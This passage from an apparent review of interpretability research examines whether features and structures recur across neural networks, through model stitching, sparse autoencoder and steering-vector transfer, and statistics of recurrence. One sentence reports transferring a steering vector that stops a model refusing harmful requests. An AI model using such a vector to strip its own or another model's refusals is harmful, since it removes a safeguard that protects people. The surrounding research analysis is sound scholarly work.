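They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics and recomputed the embeddings, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The information must have come from other words, many of which depend on the time of year. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more with August than with December. Adding a handful of highly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the numbers "one" to "seventeen" was not. No particular set of sentences is essential to the structure, which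 helps to explain why it recurs in models trained on different text.

The proofs cover word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The theory doesn't describe how a language model also uses context, for example to tell the month of May from the verb "may".

Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle but doesn't need the circle to add them. This fits an origin in the text better than one in the task, even though a circle would be a convenient way to calculate with months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested the model with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" In layer 18, the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually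 answered "February". Copying in the other direction produced 14, or sometimes 114.

### Invariance and margins

Two other theories derive waves from what a network has to do. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, start from invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes in a certain way. Suppose the input is a ring of d values and a neuron's output doesn't change when they all move round by one place. Moving the input one way has the same effect as moving the weights the other way, so the moved weights must also give the same output. Marchetti and colleagues assume that two sets of weights can only do this if one is the other multiplied by a complex number c of size 1. Then each weight is c times the one before:

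W(g + 1) = c · W(g)

After d steps the weights are back where they started, so cᵈ = 1. This means c = exp(2πik/d) for some whole number k, and the weights form a wave that completes k cycles over the d steps. The same argument works for any finite group, with irreducible representations in place of waves.

The proof requires complex-valued weights, which ordinary networks don't have. Marchetti and colleagues don't know whether attention satisfies their assumption, and they say the theory doesn't yet cover localised waves such as Gabor filters. The theory therefore explains the edge filters of image classifiers only by analogy. It doesn't directly explain number embeddings either, because a model's answer should usually change when every number goes up by one.

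Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain the waves in networks trained on modular addition. The margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer on the input where that lead is smallest, for weights of a fixed total size. When a network trains with a very small penalty on its weights, the best solution approaches the largest possible margin. Averaged over all inputs, a neuron contributes an amount proportional to

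Σⱼ û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j)

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the strengths of frequency j in its weights for the first input, the second input and the output. Each term multiplies three strengths, while the limit on size applies to their squares. A neuron that divides its weights equally between two frequencies therefore contributes 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 71% of what it would contribute with one. The largest margin requires every neuron to use a single frequency. Other solutions also add correctly, but with a smaller margin.

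This result also depends on its assumptions. The network has one hidden layer with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, where p is a prime modulus. Its neurons square their input, it trains on every possible sum, and it uses an unusual penalty based on the sum of the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths. In a network that met these conditions, nearly all of each neuron's power was in one frequency. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty, the share was around 90%, so the conclusion roughly holds without those two assumptions.

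According to the theorem, the network must also use every frequency. This is true of simple networks like the one in the proof, but not of those with a learned embedding or a second hidden layer. The theory is therefore better at explaining why these networks learn waves than which waves they learn. In their work on modular addition, He and colleagues analyse the course of training instead of the best solution. They assume that each neuron starts with a single frequency, so their analysis leaves out the competition that determines which frequency dominates.

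### Predicting where a structure will recur

If researchers know what causes a structure, they can predict which networks should have it. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument about months to other kinds of symmetry. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two chords occur together depends mostly on how they are related by transposition and inversion. Given this, the theory predicts that major and minor chords form two interleaved circles. The embeddings matched this prediction, with an average cosine of 0.98, and a small transformer trained on chord sequences had the same structure.

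If stars and constellations occur together in text according to how close they are in the sky, their embeddings should form a sphere, with finer patterns in further dimensions. Storan and colleagues found no such relation in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia (a correlation of 0.01), where many of the names usually mean something else. They did find it in four stargazing guides totaling only 131,000 tokens, and embeddings made from those guides formed a rough sphere. A small model trained only on that Wikipedia text should therefore lack the sphere, no matter how many times it is retrained.

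Five of the seven large language models the researchers examined had both the sphere and the finer patterns. This is limited evidence for the cause, because they couldn't count co-occurrences in the models' training data and checked for the symmetry in the activations instead. They had also chosen the four guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides' statistics matched the sky. Training models with and without such guides would be a stronger test.

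Knowing why a structure recurs also changes how much evidence each new example provides. If ten language models with spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 all learned from text full of round numbers, they are not ten independent pieces of evidence for a general tendency in neural networks. A model trained on text with numbers written in another base would be more informative.

Fu and colleagues probed eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. All had a κ above 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10, as expected of models trained on decimal text. For period 3, GPT-2 was at chance, but Mamba-2.8B and Llama-3-8B scored above 99. For period 7, only DeepSeek-V3 did well, with 84.4. Neither round numbers nor addition in groups of three digits explains why a model would learn remainders modulo 3 or 7, so the high scores for these periods must have another cause, which researchers have not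 yet isolated.

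## Can a tool built on one network be used on another?

Transfer is a stricter test of shared structure than a similarity score, because two networks can score high even if no tool built for one works on the other. To test transfer, researchers build a tool on network A, translate it into network B's coordinates and check whether it still works. The tool might be an SAE, a linear probe or a steering vector, which is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to the activations. If the networks share the structure that the tool relies on, a simple translation should be enough.

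### Joining two networks

The oldest version of this test is model stitching, which dates to Lenc and Vedaldi's 2015 work on image networks. A small new layer connects the first layers of network A to the last layers of network B, and only that layer is trained. If the joined network performs about as well as the originals, B's later layers can evidently use what A's early layers produce. Later studies, summarised in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025), found that an affine joining layer (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) often recovers the original performance and sometimes exceeds it.

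When a joined network beats the original, the joining layer may be doing part of the task itself. Even a very simple layer can do this. Take the two XOR networks from earlier, and join run 1's hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, to run 2's output, which adds its two inputs. Let the joining layer send h₁/2 − h₂ to both:

| a, b | Run 1's hidden neurons | After the joining layer | Run 2's own hidden neurons | Output |
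|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The joined network gets every answer right, although the two originals have no neuron in common and use different algorithms. It works because the joining layer does the subtraction that run 1's output weights normally do. The joining layer is also the affine map that comes closest to run 2's real activations, but it explains only a third of their variance. Run 1's hidden layer doesn't distinguish "a without b" from "b without a", so no translation could make run 2's detector for "a without b" work there.

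### Stitching language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined smaller and larger models from the same family. For each pair they fitted two affine maps between the residual streams, one in each direction, using 180,000 passages of web text. The maps had to reproduce the other model's activations and also undo each other. The resulting losses on next-token prediction were:

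| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Starts in small, ends in large | Starts in large, ends in small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues call this close to the original performance, which seems generous. All six joined networks did worse than the smaller model alone, five of them clearly. The network that starts in Gemma 2B and ends in 9B typically gives the right token about 40% of the probability that 9B does. Going from the small model to the large one and back worsened performance by less than 1%, but that is little evidence of shared structure, since any map into a larger space can be undone.

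The same maps can transfer an SAE from the small model to the large one. To do this, one maps the large model's activations down, applies the small model's SAE and maps the result back up. Because the maps are affine, these steps combine into a single new SAE for the large model. The new SAE left 39–52% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11–21% for the original SAE on its own model. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the new SAE's directions span no more dimensions than the small model has. However, starting further training from the transferred SAE saved 30–50% of the computation in the Pythia pair, so some of its features must have been useful.

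Probes transferred from Pythia 70M to 160M worked reasonably well on most of eight classification datasets, but they did poorly at recognising code and languages until Chen and colleagues retrained them on the larger model. Features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to content tended to transfer either well or badly. Even a successful transfer could have side effects. One feature in GPT-2 small effectively turns an attention head off by increasing the head's attention to the first token. In GPT-2 medium, the transferred feature still did this but also had the opposite effect, which Chen and colleagues don't explain.

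### A rotation between seeds

A rotation is a much more restricted translation than an affine map. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, published in May 2026, the independent researcher Jordan McCann tested whether a rotation is enough to translate between networks that differ only in their seeds. The study used a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters, trained to track nested brackets, and nine seeds of Pythia-70M.

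McCann trained an SAE on one seed, applied it to another seed's activations, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean activation. It fell as low as −6.56 in the small transformer. In Pythia, the average ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative from the third block on. McCann then used the Procrustes method to fit one rotation per pair of seeds on a single batch of text, which raised explained variance to between 0.976 and 0.990 in the small transformer and between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia.

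This is weaker evidence of matching features than it looks. When McCann gave the small transformer's SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, explained variance was still between 0.94 and 0.98. So a rotation that only lined up the main directions of two networks would restore most of the score, whether or not their individual features matched.

A better test is whether a given SAE feature activates on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, between 15% and 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation captures some structure that the seeds share, but it leaves much of each feature's behaviour unexplained.

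### How 98% of the features could match

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each seed and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. At least 98% of features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5 in the middle layers, and in Pythia the average best cosine was 0.91–0.93. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

That can't be the whole explanation, because an SAE's decoder writes into the same space that its encoder reads from. If two networks differ by a random rotation, the decoder directions of their shared features are rotated too, so the best match among 4,096 candidates in 512 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.15. Shared features should therefore match well only after the rotation is undone.

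The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and training hardly changed their decoders. The paper doesn't report whether the SAEs shared starting weights, but *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* notes that this has happened before, in the Gemma Scope collection. McCann's Pythia SAEs were trained on only 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens. That is less than a twentieth of what Borobia and colleagues used for SAEs that probably hadn't converged. If this explanation is right, both results hold, since the decoders match because of their shared starting weights and reconstruction fails because the networks' activations differ. Retraining the SAEs from different starting weights would settle whether the explanation is correct.

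McCann's strongest claim is that the rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. In Pythia, their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, and a random rotation would give √(2 × 512) = 32. The angles of their eigenvalues were also spread evenly around the circle. But a matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place would pass both tests. McCann ruled out such reorderings separately, though other structured rotations remain possible. In a LessWrong post about the study, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to scrutinise this claim in particular, along with a comparison of two checkpoints from one run, which covers only one layer.

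Nobody has tried the method on models with 10 billion parameters or more. McCann would give up the rotation account if a rotation failed to improve SAE transfer between two such models. This is a weak test, because the best rotation would beat no rotation even if the two networks had very little in common. McCann also predicts that rotating steering vectors will make them work across seeds, but the experiments used only unrotated vectors.

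### Steering vectors between models of different sizes

Other researchers have translated steering vectors between different models. A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of text, such as French and English. When an affine map translates activations from one model to another, its constant term cancels in the subtraction, so translating the steering vector requires only the matrix.

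Chen and colleagues used their map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B to transfer vectors that make a model answer in another language. They counted how many of 163 prompts got an answer in the right language, and tried 20 languages. Five of them show the range:

| Language | 9B with its own vector | 9B with the vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
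| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The French result suggests that 9B's own vector, or the strength at which Chen and colleagues applied it, was a poor choice, so the middle column isn't always a fair upper bound. The models may still share a common direction for Greek despite the Greek result, because the transfer from 9B to 2B worked on 48% of prompts. Languages that were rarer in web text tended to transfer worse, and the map was trained on web text, which may have included too little Greek.

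Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred poorly between the chat versions of the two models. Chen and colleagues suspect that the map failed on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which don't occur in ordinary web text.

Bello and colleagues fitted an affine map between the same two Gemma models on 10 million tokens, adding chat data for the chat versions. When they transferred a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests, it worked about as well as the target model's own vector, whichever model it came from. On most of the multiple-choice tasks they tested, vectors transferred from 2B to 9B also had effects similar to those of 9B's own vectors.

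Their more direct evidence of shared features is much weaker. They took SAEs for the two models, with 16,384 features each, and fitted a linear map from one list of decoder directions to the other. The total error was about 114, which they call small. But if every direction has length 1, as is standard, predicting zero everywhere would give an error of √16,384 = 128, and a fit using 3,584 coordinates would reach about 113 on random directions. The match is therefore no better than chance. This is to be expected, because they paired features by their position in the two lists, and that order is arbitrary.

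Researchers can fit a map between two models without running any text through them. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a linear map between the vectors that two models use to score each possible next token, then applies it to steering vectors. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that this method uses a sample of 100,000 tokens. Steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 had similar effects on the 8B version in most cases.

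All these transfers are between models of the same family that share a tokeniser. Bello and colleagues consider transfer between families an open problem, because when models cut text into different tokens, it is not obvious which positions to compare. They also cite a 2025 study by Oozeer and colleagues, who got mixed or negative results with affine maps and mostly used a nonlinear translation instead.

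### Translating text embeddings without pairs

Text embedding models turn a whole passage into one vector, which avoids the problem of matching tokens. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between such models without ever seeing the same passage in both. Their method, vec2vec, had one million passages from each model, with no overlap. It trains a nonlinear network so that:

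- a second network can't tell translated vectors from real ones
- translating a vector there and back returns the original
- translated vectors keep their similarities to one another.

To test it, Jha and colleagues translated held-out vectors and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same passage. It did for 82–100% of passages, depending on the pair of models. But in six of the 20 cases, the nearest vector was correct at least 99% of the time even without translation. The three models involved were all built on BERT, an older language model, and probably inherited much of their geometry from it. The evidence that translation works therefore comes from the other 14 cases, where accuracy without it was about zero.

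The translations carried over well to most tweets but often failed on medical records. For translations from a model called GTR to one called E5, accuracy was 84% on tweets and 1% on medical records, although the average cosine between translated and true vectors was almost the same (0.83 and 0.82). Medical records are probably so alike that a translated vector can be close to the right one and still be closer to hundreds of others. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

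A flexible network might have created some of the correspondence itself. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that such a network isn't needed. The method groups each model's vectors into clusters and matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another. It then fits a rotation to rough pairs based on those matches and refines it repeatedly. The final map is linear and close to a rotation. With 60,000 passages instead of two million, it matched or beat the nonlinear version. This makes the case for a shared geometry considerably stronger, because a near-rotation can do little except turn the space.

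### One dictionary for two networks

Crosscoders don't translate a finished tool. They learn one dictionary for both networks from the start, somewhat like the universal SAEs for vision models. *fmxcoders* (2026) gives the equations for several layers of one model. For two models, A and B, reading the same text, they become

z = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b)

x̂_A = D_A z + c_A and x̂_B = D_B z + c_B

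A crosscoder trained on networks A and B gives each feature one direction in A and another in B, so the networks' coordinates don't need to agree. Researchers treat a feature as exclusive to A if its direction in B has almost no length. Since the crosscoder trains on both networks, a shared feature is weaker evidence that features recur across networks than a tool that works on a network it wasn't built for.

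The number of exclusive features also depends on how one trains the crosscoder. A sparsity penalty can add the lengths of a feature's two directions, or it can join the directions into one long vector and use that vector's length (a joint penalty). If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, removing the shorter direction lowers the first penalty from 1.1 to 1, but the joint penalty only from 1.005 to 1. The first penalty therefore pushes weakly shared features towards becoming exclusive. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, including two checkpoints of the same run, and found no exclusive features with a joint penalty or with TopK. Exclusive features may therefore reflect the choice of penalty more than differences between the models.

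### Counting the translation against the claim

If a probe translated from network A works on network B, B's activations must encode the property the probe reads. If a translated steering vector works, B's later layers must also respond to that vector. Even if both work, the two networks may compute the property in different ways.

How much a success says about shared structure depends on what the translation could have done by itself. A rotation preserves every length and angle, so it can't make two differently arranged sets of activations look alike. An affine map can shrink the directions in which two networks disagree and stretch the ones in which they agree. A nonlinear map can compute a property that B doesn't represent as a direction at all. The translations above also differ greatly in how many numbers they leave free:

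| Translation | Free numbers | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation between Pythia-70M seeds | about 131,000 | One batch, same text for both |
| Rotation between 768-dimensional text embeddings (Dar's is nearly one) | about 295,000 | 60,000 passages, unpaired |
| Affine map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B (Bello and colleagues) | about 8.3 million | 10 million tokens, same text for both |

A result that relies on a map with many free parameters can still be useful, particularly if the map works on text it wasn't fitted to, but it needs stronger evidence. One could fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of B and measure how well the tool still works, since that part of its performance must come from the map alone.

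Fitting one map on general text and using it for many tools also strengthens the evidence, because each new tool tests the map without further fitting. Chen and colleagues used a single map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B to transfer vectors for six languages, and the transferred vectors worked on more than half the prompts. Six separate maps, each fitted for one language, would have been much weaker evidence.

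## Does recurrence show that the organisation is stable?

Researchers often go from finding a structure in every network they examined to saying that networks of this kind are organised that way. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Several converged networks contain the structure.
2. Those networks are independent of one another in the respects that matter.
3. The method would not have reported the structure if it had been absent.
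4. Therefore something other than chance starting conditions produces the structure and holds it in place.

The three premises support at most the first half of the conclusion, that something produces the structure. They don't show whether anything then keeps it in place.

### How many networks are enough

Suppose a structure forms in a fraction p of all training runs of a certain kind. The probability that k independent runs all contain it is pᵏ. If all k do, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05:

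p = 0.05^(1/k)

| Runs, all containing the structure | Lower bound on the recurrence rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

Li and colleagues compared four image classifiers, and Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 medium. A structure that appears in every network in samples this small could still be missing from about half of all training runs.

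The network in which a researcher first finds a structure often shouldn't count. If the researcher then looks for the structure in four others, only those four test the claim, so finding it in all five gives a bound of 0.47 instead of 0.55.

Searching through many candidate features makes it easier to mistake chance recurrence for stability. Suppose a network has 10,000 features, each of which forms in half of all runs. About 625 of them will appear in all four of four further networks by chance. Those 625 would seem universal, but about half would be missing from the next network. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing features using some networks and estimating their recurrence rate on others.

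### What counts as an independent network

The recurrence rate p is meaningful only for a specified kind of training run. Shi and colleagues define reliable agreement as a high probability that two independently trained models meet a given test of sameness. This probability is specific to each model's data distribution, amount of data, model class, objective and training procedure. If any of these changes, the earlier bound on the probability no longer applies.

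Trott's 36 Pythia networks all developed heads that attend one token back, which gives a lower bound of 0.92 on the proportion of similar networks that do so. But they all come from one model family, with the same dataset and nearly the same design. For the proportion of model families, the sample size is therefore one, and the lower bound is 0.05. Trott says he chose a narrow group on purpose, to find out whether such comparisons were workable at all.

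Models from different developers aren't fully independent. They learn from overlapping web text, and developers copy training recipes that worked for others. Developers also don't release models from runs that went badly enough to be abandoned.

Researchers select which structures to look for, as well as which networks to study. They look for curve detectors and induction heads because they can recognise a curve or define a copying rule in advance. How often these easily recognised structures recur is weak evidence of how often others do, and the attention heads that matched worst across seeds tended to be the more influential ones in later layers.

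### Errors that recur

Testing more networks does little to support the third premise. Suppose a method wrongly reports a structure in 30% of the networks that lack it. If its errors were independent, it would make five in a row only 0.24% of the time. But researchers usually apply the same method to the same text in every network, so the same error is likely to recur. For example, SAEs find plausible features in random transformers, and would do so in any number of models. Testing the method on an untrained network is therefore a better control than testing it on a sixth trained one.

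### Universal neurons during training

There is much less evidence on persistence, partly because measuring it requires saved checkpoints from several runs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five copies of GPT-2 small 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training. They applied Gurnee and colleagues' test, with the same threshold of 0.5, to one pair of copies at a time instead of averaging over all of them. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.6% and then 5.7%.

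More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, compared with about 6% expected if universality were reassigned at random. Persistence was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early middle layers.

The proportion of universal neurons is more stable than the set of neurons that are universal. If 80% of the neurons that were universal at the first checkpoint remained so at the second, they would make up 3.8 of the 5.6 percentage points there, so about a third of the universal neurons would be new. Most of the neurons had become universal before the first checkpoint, so the study provides little evidence about how they emerge.

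The 80% figure shows that recurring neurons tend to persist, but it doesn't show that they persist more than other neurons do. Networks usually change less as training goes on, so neurons that don't recur may keep their functions just as well. One could make the missing comparison by correlating every neuron's activations with its own activations at an earlier checkpoint and seeing whether recurring neurons change less than the rest.

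Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. They report that doing the same to all the non-universal neurons had a minimal effect. This is hard to believe as stated, because it would mean that GPT-2 small can do without about 94% of its 36,864 MLP neurons. The description of the method mentions "control" neurons without giving their number, so the comparison may have involved far fewer non-universal neurons. A fairer test would set equal numbers of both kinds to zero in each layer.

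Setting neurons to zero can also give misleading results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen3 model on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because these neurons gave nearly the same output for every question. The model depended on that constant signal. Universal neurons are inactive most of the time, so a constant signal is less likely to explain their effect, but the same control would be worth running on them.

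### Two runs out of fifty

Repeating one training recipe many times can show how dependable the usual outcome is, because some of the networks may fail to reach it. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models and added the five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the way documents were packed into training sequences.

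Accuracy was consistent within each size, with two exceptions. Seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model had sudden jumps in loss and ended up clearly worse than the other eight. Across all sizes, 48 of 50 runs were normal, which gives a lower bound of 0.88 on the rate of normal runs. For the largest size alone, eight of ten were normal, and the lower bound is only 0.49. Someone who had trained just four of those ten seeds, chosen at random, would have had a one-in-three chance of missing both outliers.

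Van der Wal and colleagues also summarised each checkpoint's weights with statistics such as their overall size and spread, and fitted a model that assigns every checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs went through the states in order, mostly at about the same training steps for a given model size. The two outliers deviated from this pattern well before their accuracy suffered. They entered the third state too early and never made the usual move to the fourth.

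Trott's networks include nine seeds of the 410-million-parameter model. PolyPythias added the same number at that size, so Trott's networks probably include both outliers. If so, a run can develop a recurring structure at the usual point in training and still go wrong later.

Normal runs also differ more than their accuracy suggests. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each seed's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of seed 0, and Cohen's kappa settled at about 0.5. With four equally common options, two models with that kappa pick the same answer about 62% of the time. They also report that representations stayed similar across seeds, but they measured how much linguistic information a freshly trained probe could extract from each network. Two networks can score the same on this measure with quite different neurons, heads and circuits.

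### What survives pruning

Pruning is a harsher test of persistence because it alters the finished network by setting some of its weights to zero. Borobia and colleagues pruned models by removing either the smallest weights (magnitude pruning) or the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input size (Wanda). They trained SAEs on the intact and pruned models and counted the features that matched.

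| Model and share of weights removed | Features surviving magnitude pruning | Features surviving Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 52% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 21% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 51% | 71% |

Rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match in the pruned model, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys generic features and spares specialised ones.

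The SAEs for both versions of a model may have started from the same random weights, which would allow a more mundane explanation. A TopK SAE adjusts a feature mainly when that feature is active, so the rarest features should stay closest to their starting directions. The rarest features would then be the most similar across the two SAEs, however much the network had changed. Starting the SAEs from different seeds would show which explanation is right.

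Another part of the study avoids this problem by applying one published SAE to both versions of Gemma 3. The SAE still fit the activations well after Wanda had removed half the weights, leaving 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% in the intact model. But the pruned model was useless. Its perplexity, which is roughly equivalent to guessing among that many equally likely tokens, had risen from 64 to 34,020. Activations can evidently keep their general shape even when the network can no longer use them to predict text.

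Borobia and colleagues also found that removing a surviving feature changed the output about as much as removing a lost one, with a difference of at most 1.2%. The test was probably not sensitive enough to detect a difference. To remove a feature, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. The reconstruction alone loses more than a third of the variance, and that loss probably causes most of the change in the output, whichever feature is removed.

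### What survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, is the most common change made to deployed models. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares a vision model before and after fine-tuning. The representations stayed almost identical, with a CKA similarity of about 1.0, and the original model's sparse autoencoder still explained at least 75% of the variance. Fine-tuning with the paper's own method preserved most of the model's features but increased the weight of those relevant to the new task.

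Both kinds of fine-tuning in that comparison included a penalty for moving away from the original model, so one would expect high persistence. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a suitable design for studying ordinary fine-tuning. It tracks Gemma 3 1B through training on four tasks and keeps the original SAE fixed, so any change in the features must come from the model. A fixed SAE can show old features fading, but it has no entries for new ones.

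### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that a task can allow very different organisations, which makes recurrence more surprising than if only one worked well. The paper compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Any hidden neuron's activations can be displayed as a picture in the same way.

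The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The process had no fixed goal, and the networks started small and grew as they evolved. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then built a second network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture.

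The two networks produce effectively identical pictures, but their hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the later layers, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves aren't symmetric until the output layer, and changing a weight distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's version a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect each other.

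One objection is that the trained network might look orderly along different axes. Kumar and colleagues reply that its neurons contain fine patterns that look little like a skull. Their stronger evidence comes from changing the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on a choice of axes. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained network's did not.

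This is a strong case against inferring organisation from outputs but a much weaker one against recurrence, because the two networks came from different search procedures. Networks trained by gradient descent from many seeds might all be fractured in much the same way. *Learning the identity* (2026) describes something similar in simple models, where the overall function doesn't determine what each layer does, yet gradient descent tends to produce characteristic solutions from different starting weights. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves that, in deep networks without nonlinear functions, representations match up to rotation and scale at any global minimum of a loss that approximates the effect of gradient descent with random batches. Real networks, however, are nonlinear and needn't reach a global minimum.

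The comparison is also between a picture that people selected from a vast number of uninteresting ones and an ordinary training run. The extension to language models is speculative. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They infer that it used different algorithms for the two questions, although one algorithm with unreliable inputs could make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-8B adds months with the same waves it uses for ordinary numbers, and a fractured network should lack this kind of reuse.

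If a network's organisation depends on the training procedure, changing the procedure should change the organisation. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries this by adding a second loss that rewards representations an autoencoder can easily compress. A structure that recurs under today's standard training procedure could therefore disappear under another that produces equally accurate networks.

### Many explanations of one network

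Even a single network may have many explanations. Méloux and colleagues found more than 45,000 combinations of a circuit and a consistent interpretation in a tiny XOR network. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

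This weakens the third premise, because a researcher looking for a particular interpretation will often find it in a network that fits many. Suppose two XOR networks each fit a random half of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues listed. About 14 formulas would then fit both, and any of them could be mistaken for a shared algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues accept that they studied toy networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. Yavuz's second experiment suggests that it persists. He asked three language models two-step questions, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the main character into the two-step question often changed the answer from Scar to Simba.

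Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The full set changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, and in 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change it. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the other 13. He chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirming. It is plausible, because many different disturbances can reverse a slight preference.

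Another reply is that the competing circuits are one mechanism in different forms, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. When they repeated their main tests on subject-verb agreement, circuits with different connections again worked on each other's inputs. This reply is less convincing when the methods of analysis differ too. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports 7,561 analyses of one task in GPT-2 small that produced a result. Of these, 48% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

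More demanding tests can rule out some of the alternatives. In a minimal example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), components A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. On ordinary inputs, A alone, B alone, and both together all explain the output perfectly. But forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which "B alone" fails to predict. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out "A alone". When researchers cannot run such tests, the paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit.

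Sun and Toneva argue that some ambiguity is unavoidable. If two networks share an interpretation whenever they match at some level of description, then any two networks with the same outputs share one. A meaningful comparison has to fix the level first, and the same network can then have different correct interpretations at different levels.

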